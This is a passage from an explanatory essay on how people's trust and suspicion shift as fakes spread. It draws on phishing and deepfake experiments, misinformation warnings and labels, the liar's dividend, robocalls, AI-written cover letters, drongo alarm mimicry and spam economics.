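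People shared the false headlines least in the 12.5 per cent feed, where they were rarest. Negative frequency dependence would produce the opposite pattern. However, this was also the only feed with 30 social posts, about things such as holidays, and people there shared fewer true headlines as well. Butler and colleagues suggest that people may prefer social posts to news. Participants were also trying to gain followers, and the true headlines carried the names of outlets such as the BBC, so participants had reasons to share or ignore a post besides how many fakes they had seen.

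### Rare attacks and suspicious inboxes

Email experiments are closer to the work of the accounts clerk, who has to find a few fakes among messages she needs to answer. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Each participant received 3, 15 or 60 cyberattacks (1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 per cent, and accuracy fell at an increasing rate as attacks became rarer.

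Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. The filter can still be well worth having, because even if all three attacks in the 1 per cent condition succeeded, that would be fewer than the 3.6 or so expected from 60 attacks with a success rate of 6 per cent.

Rare attacks could succeed more often because people are worse at telling them from genuine content (lower discrimination) or because people need more suspicion before they call something an attack (a stricter criterion). Research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, strongly supports the criterion explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which 1 to 30 per cent of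 images contained a target with one in which 40 to 60 per cent did.

When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, while people's ability to tell targets from other items differed by only 0.13, which could easily have been due to chance. In individual experiments, making targets rare has raised the share that people miss from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

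The true shift in criterion may be smaller than reported, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. Reading email is also a different task from finding a weapon among other objects, because the reader has to judge whether an email is really from its stated sender. Still, if discrimination stays roughly constant when targets are rare in letters, luggage and medical scans, it would be surprising if the rarity of phishing emails mainly made people less able to see the signs.

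Feedback after each decision made the shift larger in the search experiments. When people sort single items into categories without feedback, the shift can reverse, and they start to include borderline items in a category as it becomes rarer. If that applied to fakes, people who never learned the answers might call more genuine videos fake as fakes became rarer. They might also become more lenient as fakes spread, although Caruso and colleagues describe the effect only for categories that become rarer. Most viewers of faked videos get no quick feedback, so their criterion may move less than in a laboratory, or even in the wrong direction.

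Training people on an unusually high share of fakes can make them more suspicious later. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained three groups to detect phishing, using sets of emails that were 25, 50 or 75 per cent phishing. They then tested everyone on new emails, 20 per cent of which were phishing. People trained on a higher share of phishing caught more of it in the test, but they also rejected more honest emails. At least part of their apparent improvement was therefore greater suspicion carried over from training, which was less appropriate in the test because phishing was rarer.

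The group later reported some improvement in discrimination. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) say that more frequent phishing during training develops people's sensitivity to it and also affects their response bias, another name for the criterion. They found that detailed feedback helped more than just telling people whether they were right. So both sensitivity and the criterion may change, but frequent practice with explanations is very different from getting more fakes in an ordinary inbox, where nobody tells people which messages are fake.

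### One hundred messages

To see the effects of a moving criterion, suppose a woman receives 100 messages, and a share p of them are fake. We give each message a score for how suspicious it makes her. Honest messages score 0 on average and fakes score d′ on average, and each kind's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

With these curves, a score of x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a fake as from an honest message. If believing a fake and rejecting an honest message are equally costly, she should reject a message when that ratio, multiplied by p, exceeds 1 − p. That happens when the score is above

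d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

The term d′/2 is halfway between the two averages. The other term is zero when half the messages are fake, raises the cutoff when fakes are rarer, and lowers it when they are more common.

If d′ is 1, the cutoff is 2.7 when 10 per cent of messages are fake, 0.5 when half are and −1.7 when 90 per cent are. A d′ of 1 is between the figure of about 0.6 for people judging AI images and the cashier's 1.5 for banknotes.

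| Prevalence of fakes | Share of fakes she believes | Fakes she believes | Share of honest messages she rejects | Honest messages she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 9.6 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.3 of 90 |
| 30% | 64% | 19.1 of 30 | 9% | 6.2 of 70 |
| 50% | 31% | 15.4 of 50 | 31% | 15.4 of 50 |
| 70% | 9% | 6.2 of 70 | 64% | 19.1 of 30 |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0.3 of 90 | 96% | 9.6 of 10 |

As fakes spread, the share she believes falls from the start, but the number she believes first doubles, peaking at about 19 when a third of her messages are fake. That number then falls, and when 90 per cent of her messages are fake she believes almost none of the fakes. By then she also rejects nearly every honest message.

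Her skill is the same in every row. When 10 per cent of messages are fake, it hardly helps her, because believing everything would lead to 10 mistakes and her careful judgement leads to 9.9. At 90 per cent, she would do almost as well by deleting everything unread. Her skill helps most when fakes and honest messages are about equally common, although she also makes the most mistakes then.

### How much depends on the assumptions

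The example assumes that her ability to tell fakes from real content stays fixed, but it could improve if common fakes led her to check more. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, found this in 122 children aged four to seven. The more false statements the children had heard, the more evidence they gathered before accepting a claim on a new subject, and they also became better at catching misinformation. But that improvement depended on falsehoods the children could detect, and people can't learn this way from AI fakes that are too convincing to detect.

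Adults can learn from examples too. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* reports that studying examples of true and false headlines can help people tell them apart better. In the sharing experiment, Butler and colleagues asked some participants to consider accuracy before they saw the feed. Those participants shared fewer false headlines but not significantly fewer true ones. General suspicion alone would not explain this difference.

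If the woman's d′ rose from 1 to 2 as the prevalence of fakes rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the number of fakes she believed would fall from 9.6 to 7.9. If her d′ stayed at 1, that number would rise to 15.4. With a d′ of 2, she would accept nearly half of the honest messages even if 90 per cent of her messages were fake.

Better fakes would have the opposite effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a study of personalised phishing with 101 participants, found that 12 per cent of people clicked on links in the control emails, compared with 54 per cent both for emails written by human experts and for emails AI produced without human help. If clicking means believing and the groups were equally suspicious, that gap corresponds to a drop in d′ of about 1.3, which is more than the woman's entire d′ of 1 in the example. Some of the gap may come from more interesting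 email subjects, and each group had only about 25 people. But even a drop in her d′ to 0.5 would raise the number of fakes she believed at 50 per cent prevalence from 15 to 20.

Software can also tell fakes from honest messages for her. In the same phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, classified 97.25 per cent of 381 emails correctly and flagged no honest ones. If a filter removed 48 of the 50 fakes from the woman's inbox and left all 50 honest messages, she would probably believe both remaining fakes, as the prevalence paradox implies. But she would be fooled by 2 fakes instead of 15, and would reject hardly any honest messages.

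The example also assumes that she knows the prevalence of fakes. If half her messages are fake but she still uses the cutoff for 10 per cent, she believes 48 of the 50 fakes. If she then adopts the cutoff for 50 per cent and keeps it after prevalence falls to 10 per cent, she rejects 28 of the 90 honest messages and still believes 3 of the 10 fakes. Slow adjustment therefore helps deceivers while fakes are spreading and harms honest senders after fakes become rarer. Both delays are plausible because intuitions persisted in the headline experiments.

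Laboratory studies may distort how suspicious people seem. Butler and colleagues note that researchers often make half the headlines false, although real feeds usually contain far less misinformation. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* acknowledges the same limitation in its test of phishing emails. A meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, which Reporterzy.info summarises, found that people in news experiments more often reject true headlines than believe false ones. They might be less suspicious at home, where they expect most headlines to be true and nobody has asked them to look for fakes. Pfänder and Altay suggest that the format may also have made people suspicious, because most of the experiments showed headlines as Facebook-style posts, which people trust less than news sites.

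A person may also apply a stricter criterion to some claims than to others. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates people's general tendency to call information true from their tendency to accept what fits their views, which it calls myside bias. A voter who has seen many political deepfakes could become much harder to fool with fakes that make her own party's candidate look bad, yet remain almost as easy to fool with fakes that do the same to the opponent. Her average criterion would then overstate her protection against the fakes most likely to appeal to her.

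The criterion also shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. If believing a fake is four times as bad for the woman as rejecting an honest message, she should be suspicious sooner. The number of fakes she believes then peaks at about 7, when only 15 per cent of her messages are fake. But she also rejects more honest messages, and when half her messages are fake, she rejects 81 per cent of the honest ones.

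Finally, the example holds the total at 100 messages, so every new fake replaces an honest message. Fakes made with AI are more likely to add to the messages people already receive. If she always gets 90 honest messages and the number of fakes rises from 10 to 90, she believes about 28 fakes, rather than the 15 in the table. If the number of fakes rises to 810, she believes only about 3, but she also rejects 86 of the 90 honest messages.

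She is also unlikely to read all 900 messages. If she has time for only 100 and picks them at random, about 10 will be honest, and she will never open the other 80 honest ones. Getting better at spotting fakes would not help her find those unless she could use that skill to choose which messages to open.

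## Whether distrust spreads to honest content

The woman with 100 messages rejected honest ones because she knew that many of the others were fake. People can also become suspicious without encountering any fakes, after seeing a news report or a warning about them. Warnings are convenient for studying spillover because researchers can choose at random who sees one.

### Warnings about misinformation and deepfakes

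*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested three common ways of fighting misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Except for a control group, participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and each kind came in two versions. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The table gives the American results as differences from the control group, in points on the rating scale.

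| What participants saw | Fall in belief in false claims | Fall in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that focused on who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that focused on the claim itself | 0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting false news | 0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | 0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
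| The same coverage, adding that misinformation is rare | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Fact-checks offered the best trade-off between reducing belief in false claims and preserving belief in true ones. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true claims almost as much as belief in false ones. Adding that misinformation is rare didn't prevent this, so just mentioning misinformation may be enough to make people doubt what they read next.

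In Poland, four of the six kinds of post lowered belief in true claims, and ordinary news coverage made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were in the same direction but none was statistically significant. When the team questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. However, participants saw only two posts, and someone who reads about misinformation every day might not have time to recover.

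Warnings about deepfakes have a similar effect on belief in real videos. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a notice above the video warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

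A second experiment used only a real clip from 2002, in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican, so his promise might have surprised them.

Participants rated their agreement that the video was fake on a scale from −3 to 3. The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake, 0.73 for the real video of the actor and 0.26 for the clip of Romney. The share who agreed that the Romney clip was a deepfake rose from 24 to 35 per cent. The notice also reduced the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

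Without the notice, viewers couldn't tell the real video of the actor from the deepfake, so their d′ was close to zero. The notice didn't give them a way to tell the two apart, so any extra suspicion would apply to both. The notice was also a poor guide to what they were likely to see elsewhere, because political deepfakes were uncommon in 2020.

The notice appeared directly above the video, though, and participants answered shortly afterwards. Someone who reads an article about deepfakes a few days before watching a speech may react less strongly.

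### Whether training can avoid the spillover

Warnings often reduce belief in false items more than belief in true ones, as the fact-checks did. A change of criterion can produce this pattern without any improvement in discrimination. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1.5 believes 98 per cent of true stories and 69 per cent of false ones. After a warning she demands more evidence, and now believes 84 per cent of true stories and 31 per cent of false ones. Her d′ is still 1.5, but the gap has grown from 29 to 53 percentage points. It grew because most of the true stories had been well above her old cutoff, while many of the false ones had only just passed it.

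Higham makes this objection to studies that measure discernment as the difference between two average ratings. Hoes and colleagues used such a measure when they found that fact-checks improved Americans' discernment, so part of the improvement may be a change of criterion.

Taking the objection into account changed the apparent results of two popular online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Both rely on "inoculation", the idea that people exposed to a weak dose of misleading techniques will resist a stronger one later. In *Bad News*, players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. Several studies had reported that the games made people better at spotting false news.

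Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of those studies using signal detection measures in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. People who played the inoculation games became more suspicious than people who played Tetris or did nothing, by about 0.41 standard deviations. They were only 0.08 standard deviations better at telling true news from fake, a difference that could easily be chance.

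Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the *Bad News* experiment with more true items. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 353 undergraduates rated 24 false tweets and 8 true ones before and after playing. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51.

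The largest analysis so far, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), found instead that inoculation didn't make people more suspicious overall. It pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford writes that this result moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But he points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies, which might share a flaw. For instance, if the false items had unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to spot them without getting better at spotting real misinformation.

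In a study of 1,002 people in India, participants got better at telling real headlines from fake ones after playing *Bad News*. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave half of 150 Indian participants the sets in one order and the other half the reverse order, and found no significant improvement. They found no significant increase in suspicion either, so the game doesn't always make people distrust honest content.

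Feedback may be a better way to help people tell true content from false, because they learn when they have wrongly rejected something true. Outside an experiment, someone who dismisses a true story seldom finds out. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* reports that inoculation games with feedback helped people more than the games without it, mainly by making them better at recognising real news.

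In one of those experiments, with 2,558 people, discrimination improved by only 0.06 standard deviations among people who got feedback, according to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary. Suspicion in that group rose more, by 0.16 standard deviations, but less than the 0.35 rise among people who only played the game.

Short written tips can also help people judge news without making them distrust all of it. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips that encouraged scepticism of false news, trust in reliable news, or both. All three kinds made people better at telling true headlines from false ones and more discerning about which they shared. The tips about reliable news made people accept and share more true stories and raised their trust in traditional media.

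Altay and colleagues also varied the proportion of true news that participants saw. Tips that encouraged only trust or only scepticism worked best when half the news was true. The mixed tips worked best when three-quarters of the news was true, the most realistic proportion they tested.

Other trials of media literacy have had less consistent results. Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026), in *Brief and Effective*, found that tips significantly improved discernment in a representative sample of Slovak adults. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a German trial with 2,666 adults, tested teaching people to investigate a news source or search for evidence about a claim. Both methods brought small improvements, some of which could have been due to chance. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips made American adults more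 sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

Spillover is therefore a common result of warnings, but people can avoid it if they learn something that separates true items from false ones.

### Warnings and labels about AI

Learning what AI can do seems to make people doubt news in general. In an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025, *Echoes of Doubt*) tested the effects of videos about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. The videos made participants more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling false news from genuine news. The videos did not explain how to recognise AI-made content. Much news coverage of AI also tells readers that fakes are convincing without explaining how to check for them.

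More practical training may do better. In an article republished by The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes. But if people also called more real videos fake, some of that improvement would come from greater suspicion.

Labels are more precise than general warnings because they mark individual items. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI image. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

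Labels lowered belief in both true and false claims with AI images. When labels were in use, people also found false claims with human-made images more credible, perhaps because some participants took the absence of a label as a sign that a post was reliable. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

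This happens because a label saying how an image was made is a poor guide to whether the accompanying claim is true. Suppose a local newspaper illustrates an accurate article about flood defences with a labelled AI image, while someone else posts a real photograph of an old flood and claims it happened last night. The label makes the newspaper less believable and may make the false post more believable.

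Still, distrusting the labelled posts may have been partly reasonable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. If nearly all the AI images people see come with false claims, the label is useful evidence against a claim. But the team took its posts from fact-checking sites, which mostly collect doubtful material, so honest uses of AI images may be much more common elsewhere.

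Labels on text have a similar drawback. *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"*, from the technology site The Decoder, describes two experiments by University of Zurich researchers with nearly 2,000 participants. Labeling headlines as AI-generated made participants find them less credible and less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were accurate. This was true even of headlines written by humans. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article.

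But labels don't always reduce belief. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which an AI label didn't stop people from believing political messages. The results may differ because a policy argument can persuade readers regardless of who wrote it, whereas readers have to trust a news headline's author to have checked the facts.

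In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Americans who twice saw a deepfake of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi thought worse of her than those who saw it once, although they didn't find its claims any more believable. The damage was mostly temporary.

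Measuring only whether viewers can tell if a video is real therefore misses some of its influence. A viewer might correctly reject a deepfake of Pelosi but still like her less, and then wrongly reject the next genuine clip.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit these doubts by calling it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. It should grow as fakes become more common.

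Suppose that politicians always deny fake scandal videos and also deny half of the genuine ones. If 1 per cent of scandal videos are fake, a denied video has a 2 per cent chance of being fake. If 30 per cent are fake, the chance is 46 per cent. As fakes become more common, people may grow more suspicious of them, but they also have more reason to believe a politician who denies a genuine video.

False denials can also become less effective as they become more common. If every guilty politician denied every genuine video, voters would learn nothing from a denial, and the chance that a denied video was fake would fall from 46 to 30 per cent. That is still far higher than when fakes were rare, so a guilty politician would keep much of the benefit even if voters ignored denials.

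In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report evidence from several studies that public figures can gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. Their journal article, *The Liar's Dividend*, describes five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal and then saw an invented response from the politician involved. Some responses stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and others accused political opponents of spreading lies.

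Both kinds of response raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. They worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video. Neither reduced people's general trust in the media.

It is encouraging that the excuse failed against video, but these experiments came before today's video generators. People may have rejected the excuse because they thought video was hard to fake. In the Romney experiment, one short notice raised the share of people who called a genuine clip fake by about ten percentage points, which suggests that confidence in video can weaken easily.

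People have already used the excuse outside experiments. In September 2025, reporters asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although a White House official had already told reporters it showed routine maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. His joke is a minor example, and it isn't clear that many people believed him.

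People also sometimes disbelieve genuine videos that their subject hasn't denied. Ternovski and colleagues recall that some of Trump's supporters called the video in which he conceded the 2020 election a deepfake. They also describe how Pennsylvania police accused a woman of faking a video of cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his naked eye.

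### Unanswered phone calls

People's stated trust can change without a change in how they judge particular items, and vice versa. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian found that seeing more false headlines lowered people's trust in the news but not their belief in the headlines themselves. The posts that Hoes and colleagues tested changed people's judgements of claims but mostly didn't change their trust in institutions. In both experiments, participants lost nothing by saying that they distrusted something true. Behaviour is better evidence, because people can lose out by ignoring an honest message.

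Robocalls (automated calls, many of them fraudulent) give some idea of how people respond to years of unwanted messages. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten US adults said they didn't usually answer mobile calls from numbers they didn't recognise.

That is self-reported, but Pew had also measured people's behaviour through its own telephone polls. In 1997 it got interviews from 36 per cent of the households it tried to reach. That figure had fallen to 9 per cent by 2012, stayed there for several years, then fell to 6 per cent by 2018 as robocalls surged.

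The change from 9 to 6 per cent means that a pollster who wants 1,000 interviews must try about 50 per cent more numbers. Most of the long decline came before robocalls surged, so they can't explain it. Pew suggested that spam filters, which sometimes flagged pollsters' numbers by mistake, could also have contributed to the later drop.

Most people hadn't given up on every unknown caller. About two-thirds of those in the 2020 survey said they would not answer such calls but would listen to a voicemail, while 14 per cent said they would usually ignore the voicemail too. Voicemail allows an easy check of the kind described earlier. A hospital can leave its name and number, and the patient can compare the number with the one on her appointment letter.

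The check helps some honest callers more than others. It helps pollsters less, because they need strangers to talk for several minutes and a voicemail seldom persuades anyone to call back. Pew moved much of its work online and began recruiting participants by post. It could afford to do this, but a small charity that depends on phoning strangers might not.

Voicemail also worked as a check because most robocallers didn't leave convincing personal messages. A cloned voice that mentions the patient's real doctor would make that check less useful.

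### Cover letters after AI writing tools

Employers have had a similar problem with cover letters since AI made them easy to write. A letter written by AI may contain nothing false but still give the false impression that the applicant read the advert closely and took trouble over the reply. Before language models, a tailored letter was hard to write without that effort, so employers could learn something useful about the applicant from it.

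Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They measured how closely each application matched the job advert. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards.

Galdin and Silbert then used a formal model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications told employers nothing about ability. The most able fifth of workers would get hired 19 per cent less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures are simulated, and real letters may still contain some useful information. But the simulation is a good illustration of spillover, because able workers lose jobs when their honest letters no longer stand out.

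In another study of an online job platform, *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye (2025) examined how employers adapted after the platform introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter matched the advert and whether the applicant heard back fell by 51 per cent. Employers gave more weight to other evidence, including applicants' previous work.

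These employers relied less on application letters, which had become easy to produce, and more on evidence that a language model can't produce in a few seconds, but they didn't start to distrust every applicant. The change probably favours people who already have a work history over capable newcomers, who could once have impressed an employer with a careful letter.

### When lower trust is accurate

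The payoff rule can show when greater suspicion is a mistake. A warning lowered one reader's belief in true stories from 98 to 84 per cent and her belief in false ones from 69 to 31 per cent. If believing a false story is as bad as rejecting a true one, the warning helps her only when more than about 26 per cent of the stories she sees are false. If believing a false story is four times as bad, that threshold falls to about 8 per cent.

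The actual share of false stories in news is probably much lower. *Striking the balance between fake and real* cites earlier research suggesting that misinformation and disinformation make up less than 1 per cent of the information people get through digital media. If 1 per cent of 1,000 stories were false, the warning would stop the reader from believing about 4 of the 10 false ones, but would also make her reject about 135 more of the true ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if believing a false story were at least about 35 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

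That may be so for a message that could empty her bank account, but it is unlikely for most political headlines. The same suspicion can also be excessive in one channel and sensible in another. It is probably a mistake to doubt every article in an established newspaper after seeing deepfakes on social media, but it is sensible to let an unknown call go to voicemail if most unknown callers are robocallers.

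Accurate distrust can still leave everyone worse off than before fakes appeared. The employers on Freelancer.com were right to rely less on letters that were no longer very informative, but able applicants lost work and employers found it harder to identify them.

When people are more suspicious than the share of fakes justifies, tips that encourage trust in reliable news can help, as they did in the experiment by Altay, De Angelis and Hoes. If the suspicion is accurate, reassurance would only lead more people to be deceived, so honest senders need a signal that is harder to fake, such as a work history or a trustworthy record of where a video came from.

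## How deceivers respond

Honest senders can look for signals that are harder to fake, but deceivers can change their signals too. If everyone fully trusts a new trick at first, what they learned from the old one protects them very little. How much learning limits deception therefore depends on how quickly deceivers can change tricks and whether distrust of one trick carries over to the next.

### A bird that changes its alarm call

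The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa, spends over a quarter of its time following other animals. When it sees a predator it gives an alarm call, and its neighbours, such as pied babblers and meerkats, run for cover. It also gives false alarms when a neighbour has found a large piece of food, then takes the food when the neighbour flees. Drongos steal 23 per cent of their food by weight.

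In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower et al. (2014) tested why the victims don't learn to ignore these calls. They gave food to 22 wild babblers and played each one three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. The babblers resumed feeding sooner after the third call if all three were the same. If the third was different, they stayed alarmed for as long as before, so their distrust of one call hadn't spread to the other.

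Wild drongos take advantage of this. Each has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many copied from other species. In 151 observed repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call 74 per cent of the time. They were more likely to change it if the last attempt had failed. Changing the call after a failure also made the next theft more likely to succeed, although that result comes from only 60 attempts.

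Babblers that ignored drongos would lose a useful lookout, because the drongos' honest alarms let them spend less time watching for predators and more time feeding. Flower and his colleagues suggest that the trick might still fail if victims eventually get used to every call a drongo has, or if they recognise the individual bird and distrust all its calls. People can do something similar by distrusting every unexpected request for money, whatever the story, or by remembering which company misled them.

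### How fast a deceiver needs to change

The learning rule for predators shows how much a change of format is worth. Suppose a woman's trust in one format, such as texts about unpaid parcels, starts at 1 and falls by a fifth each time she meets a fake of that kind. If her trust is also the chance that the next fake fools her, the first five succeed with probabilities of 100, 80, 64, 51 and 41 per cent. The average is 67 per cent. Over n encounters with the same format, her average trust is

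(1 − 0.8ⁿ)/(0.2n).

| Encounters before the format changes | Average trust | Successful deceptions in 50 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50 |
| 5 | 67% | 34 |
| 10 | 45% | 22 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 |

Because she learns, each format will fool her only about five times, however often she sees it. But a deceiver who keeps inventing new formats can fool her any number of times.

The example assumes she learns from every fake. If she discovers only half of them, her trust falls by an average of a tenth per encounter. Her average trust is then 82 per cent when the format changes every 5 encounters and 20 per cent when it changes every 50.

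It also assumes that each new format starts with her full trust. If a change of format restores only half of the trust she has lost, a deceiver who changes every five encounters gets an average of about 40 per cent instead of 67. If it restores none, changing formats is useless. The betting game described earlier came close to that last case, since an AI system's errors on one topic lowered people's bets on another almost as much as on the first. But those people knew that the same system was answering both kinds of question, whereas a scammer's next message usually comes from a different name.

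*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) complicates the idea that the faster side wins. It models a game in which a sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The sender wins if the receiver gets the answer wrong. Players then tend to copy others in the same role who did better.

In an infinitely large population, the strategies rise and fall in a cycle. Lying spreads while most receivers believe senders, and disbelief spreads once most senders lie. Senders then do better by telling the truth to receivers who won't believe it, which eventually makes belief worthwhile again.

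In a finite population, chance ends the cycle, leaving all senders with one strategy and all receivers with one. The side that changes more slowly is more likely to win, because the faster side tends to settle on a strategy first and the slower side can then adopt the best reply. For example, if all senders have become liars, receivers can respond by no longer believing them.

The drongo's success doesn't contradict this result, because senders in the model have only two strategies and can't invent a third. Once one has died out, they can only use the other. Receivers in the model also have an easier task than real people often do, since anyone who disbelieves a lie about a coin knows how it landed. A customer who rejects a fake warning from her bank still doesn't know whether her account is safe. Even so, the model suggests that if scammers all copy the most successful text message, they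 make it easier for everyone else to learn what to avoid.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Most people learned to ignore email spam years ago, but it continued. Spam is an imperfect test case for deception because some of it advertises real products and some buyers presumably know roughly what they are getting.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how rarely spam led to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. They counted a visit to the online pharmacy's purchase page as a sale.

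| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 |
| Emails accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers had access to only about 1.5 per cent of the network. Scaling up from that share, they estimated that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day on average, and $9,500 on days when it was active. If it were active every day, it would earn about $3.5 million a year. They warned strongly against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

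If the spammers split the revenue equally with the pharmacy's operators, they earned about $4 per million emails. Hiring someone to send that many would have cost almost $80. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, at little extra cost per message. Such a sender has reason to continue even when almost nobody believes the emails. If half as many recipients fell for them, he could make up the loss by sending twice as many, as long as his network could handle the volume.

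Spammers don't bear the costs they impose on others. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Even if buyers had lost all of that $200 million through deception, their losses would have equalled only about 1 per cent of the cost to Americans. Disbelief had made each message almost worthless to its sender, but the total harm was still large, and nearly all of it came from something other than people falling for the offers.

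### Filters, banks and human learning

Filters stopped a great deal of spam before recipients could judge whether to believe it. In the Storm study, about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy emails sent to test accounts at Gmail reached the inbox, compared with about 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through 131 in 100,000. But the three webmail providers accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses that Storm targeted, and many smaller domains seemed to have no effective filter.

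Nobody knows how many of the 82.7 million accepted emails reached an inbox, so the study can't show how many people saw one and ignored it. Only 1 in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything, perhaps because they were suspicious or because they didn't want its products. Two other Storm campaigns used a fake electronic postcard and an April Fool joke to spread malicious software, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless program. About 1 in 12 visitors ran it, so years of experience with spam hadn't stopped many of those who clicked from running a stranger's program.

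Response rates also were lowest in the United States and highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria. Most countries with high response rates to the pharmacy spam also had high rates for the postcard spam. Kanich and colleagues took this as a sign that the differences came from filter quality and users' education about spam rather than local demand for the products, but their data can't separate the effects of filters from those of education.

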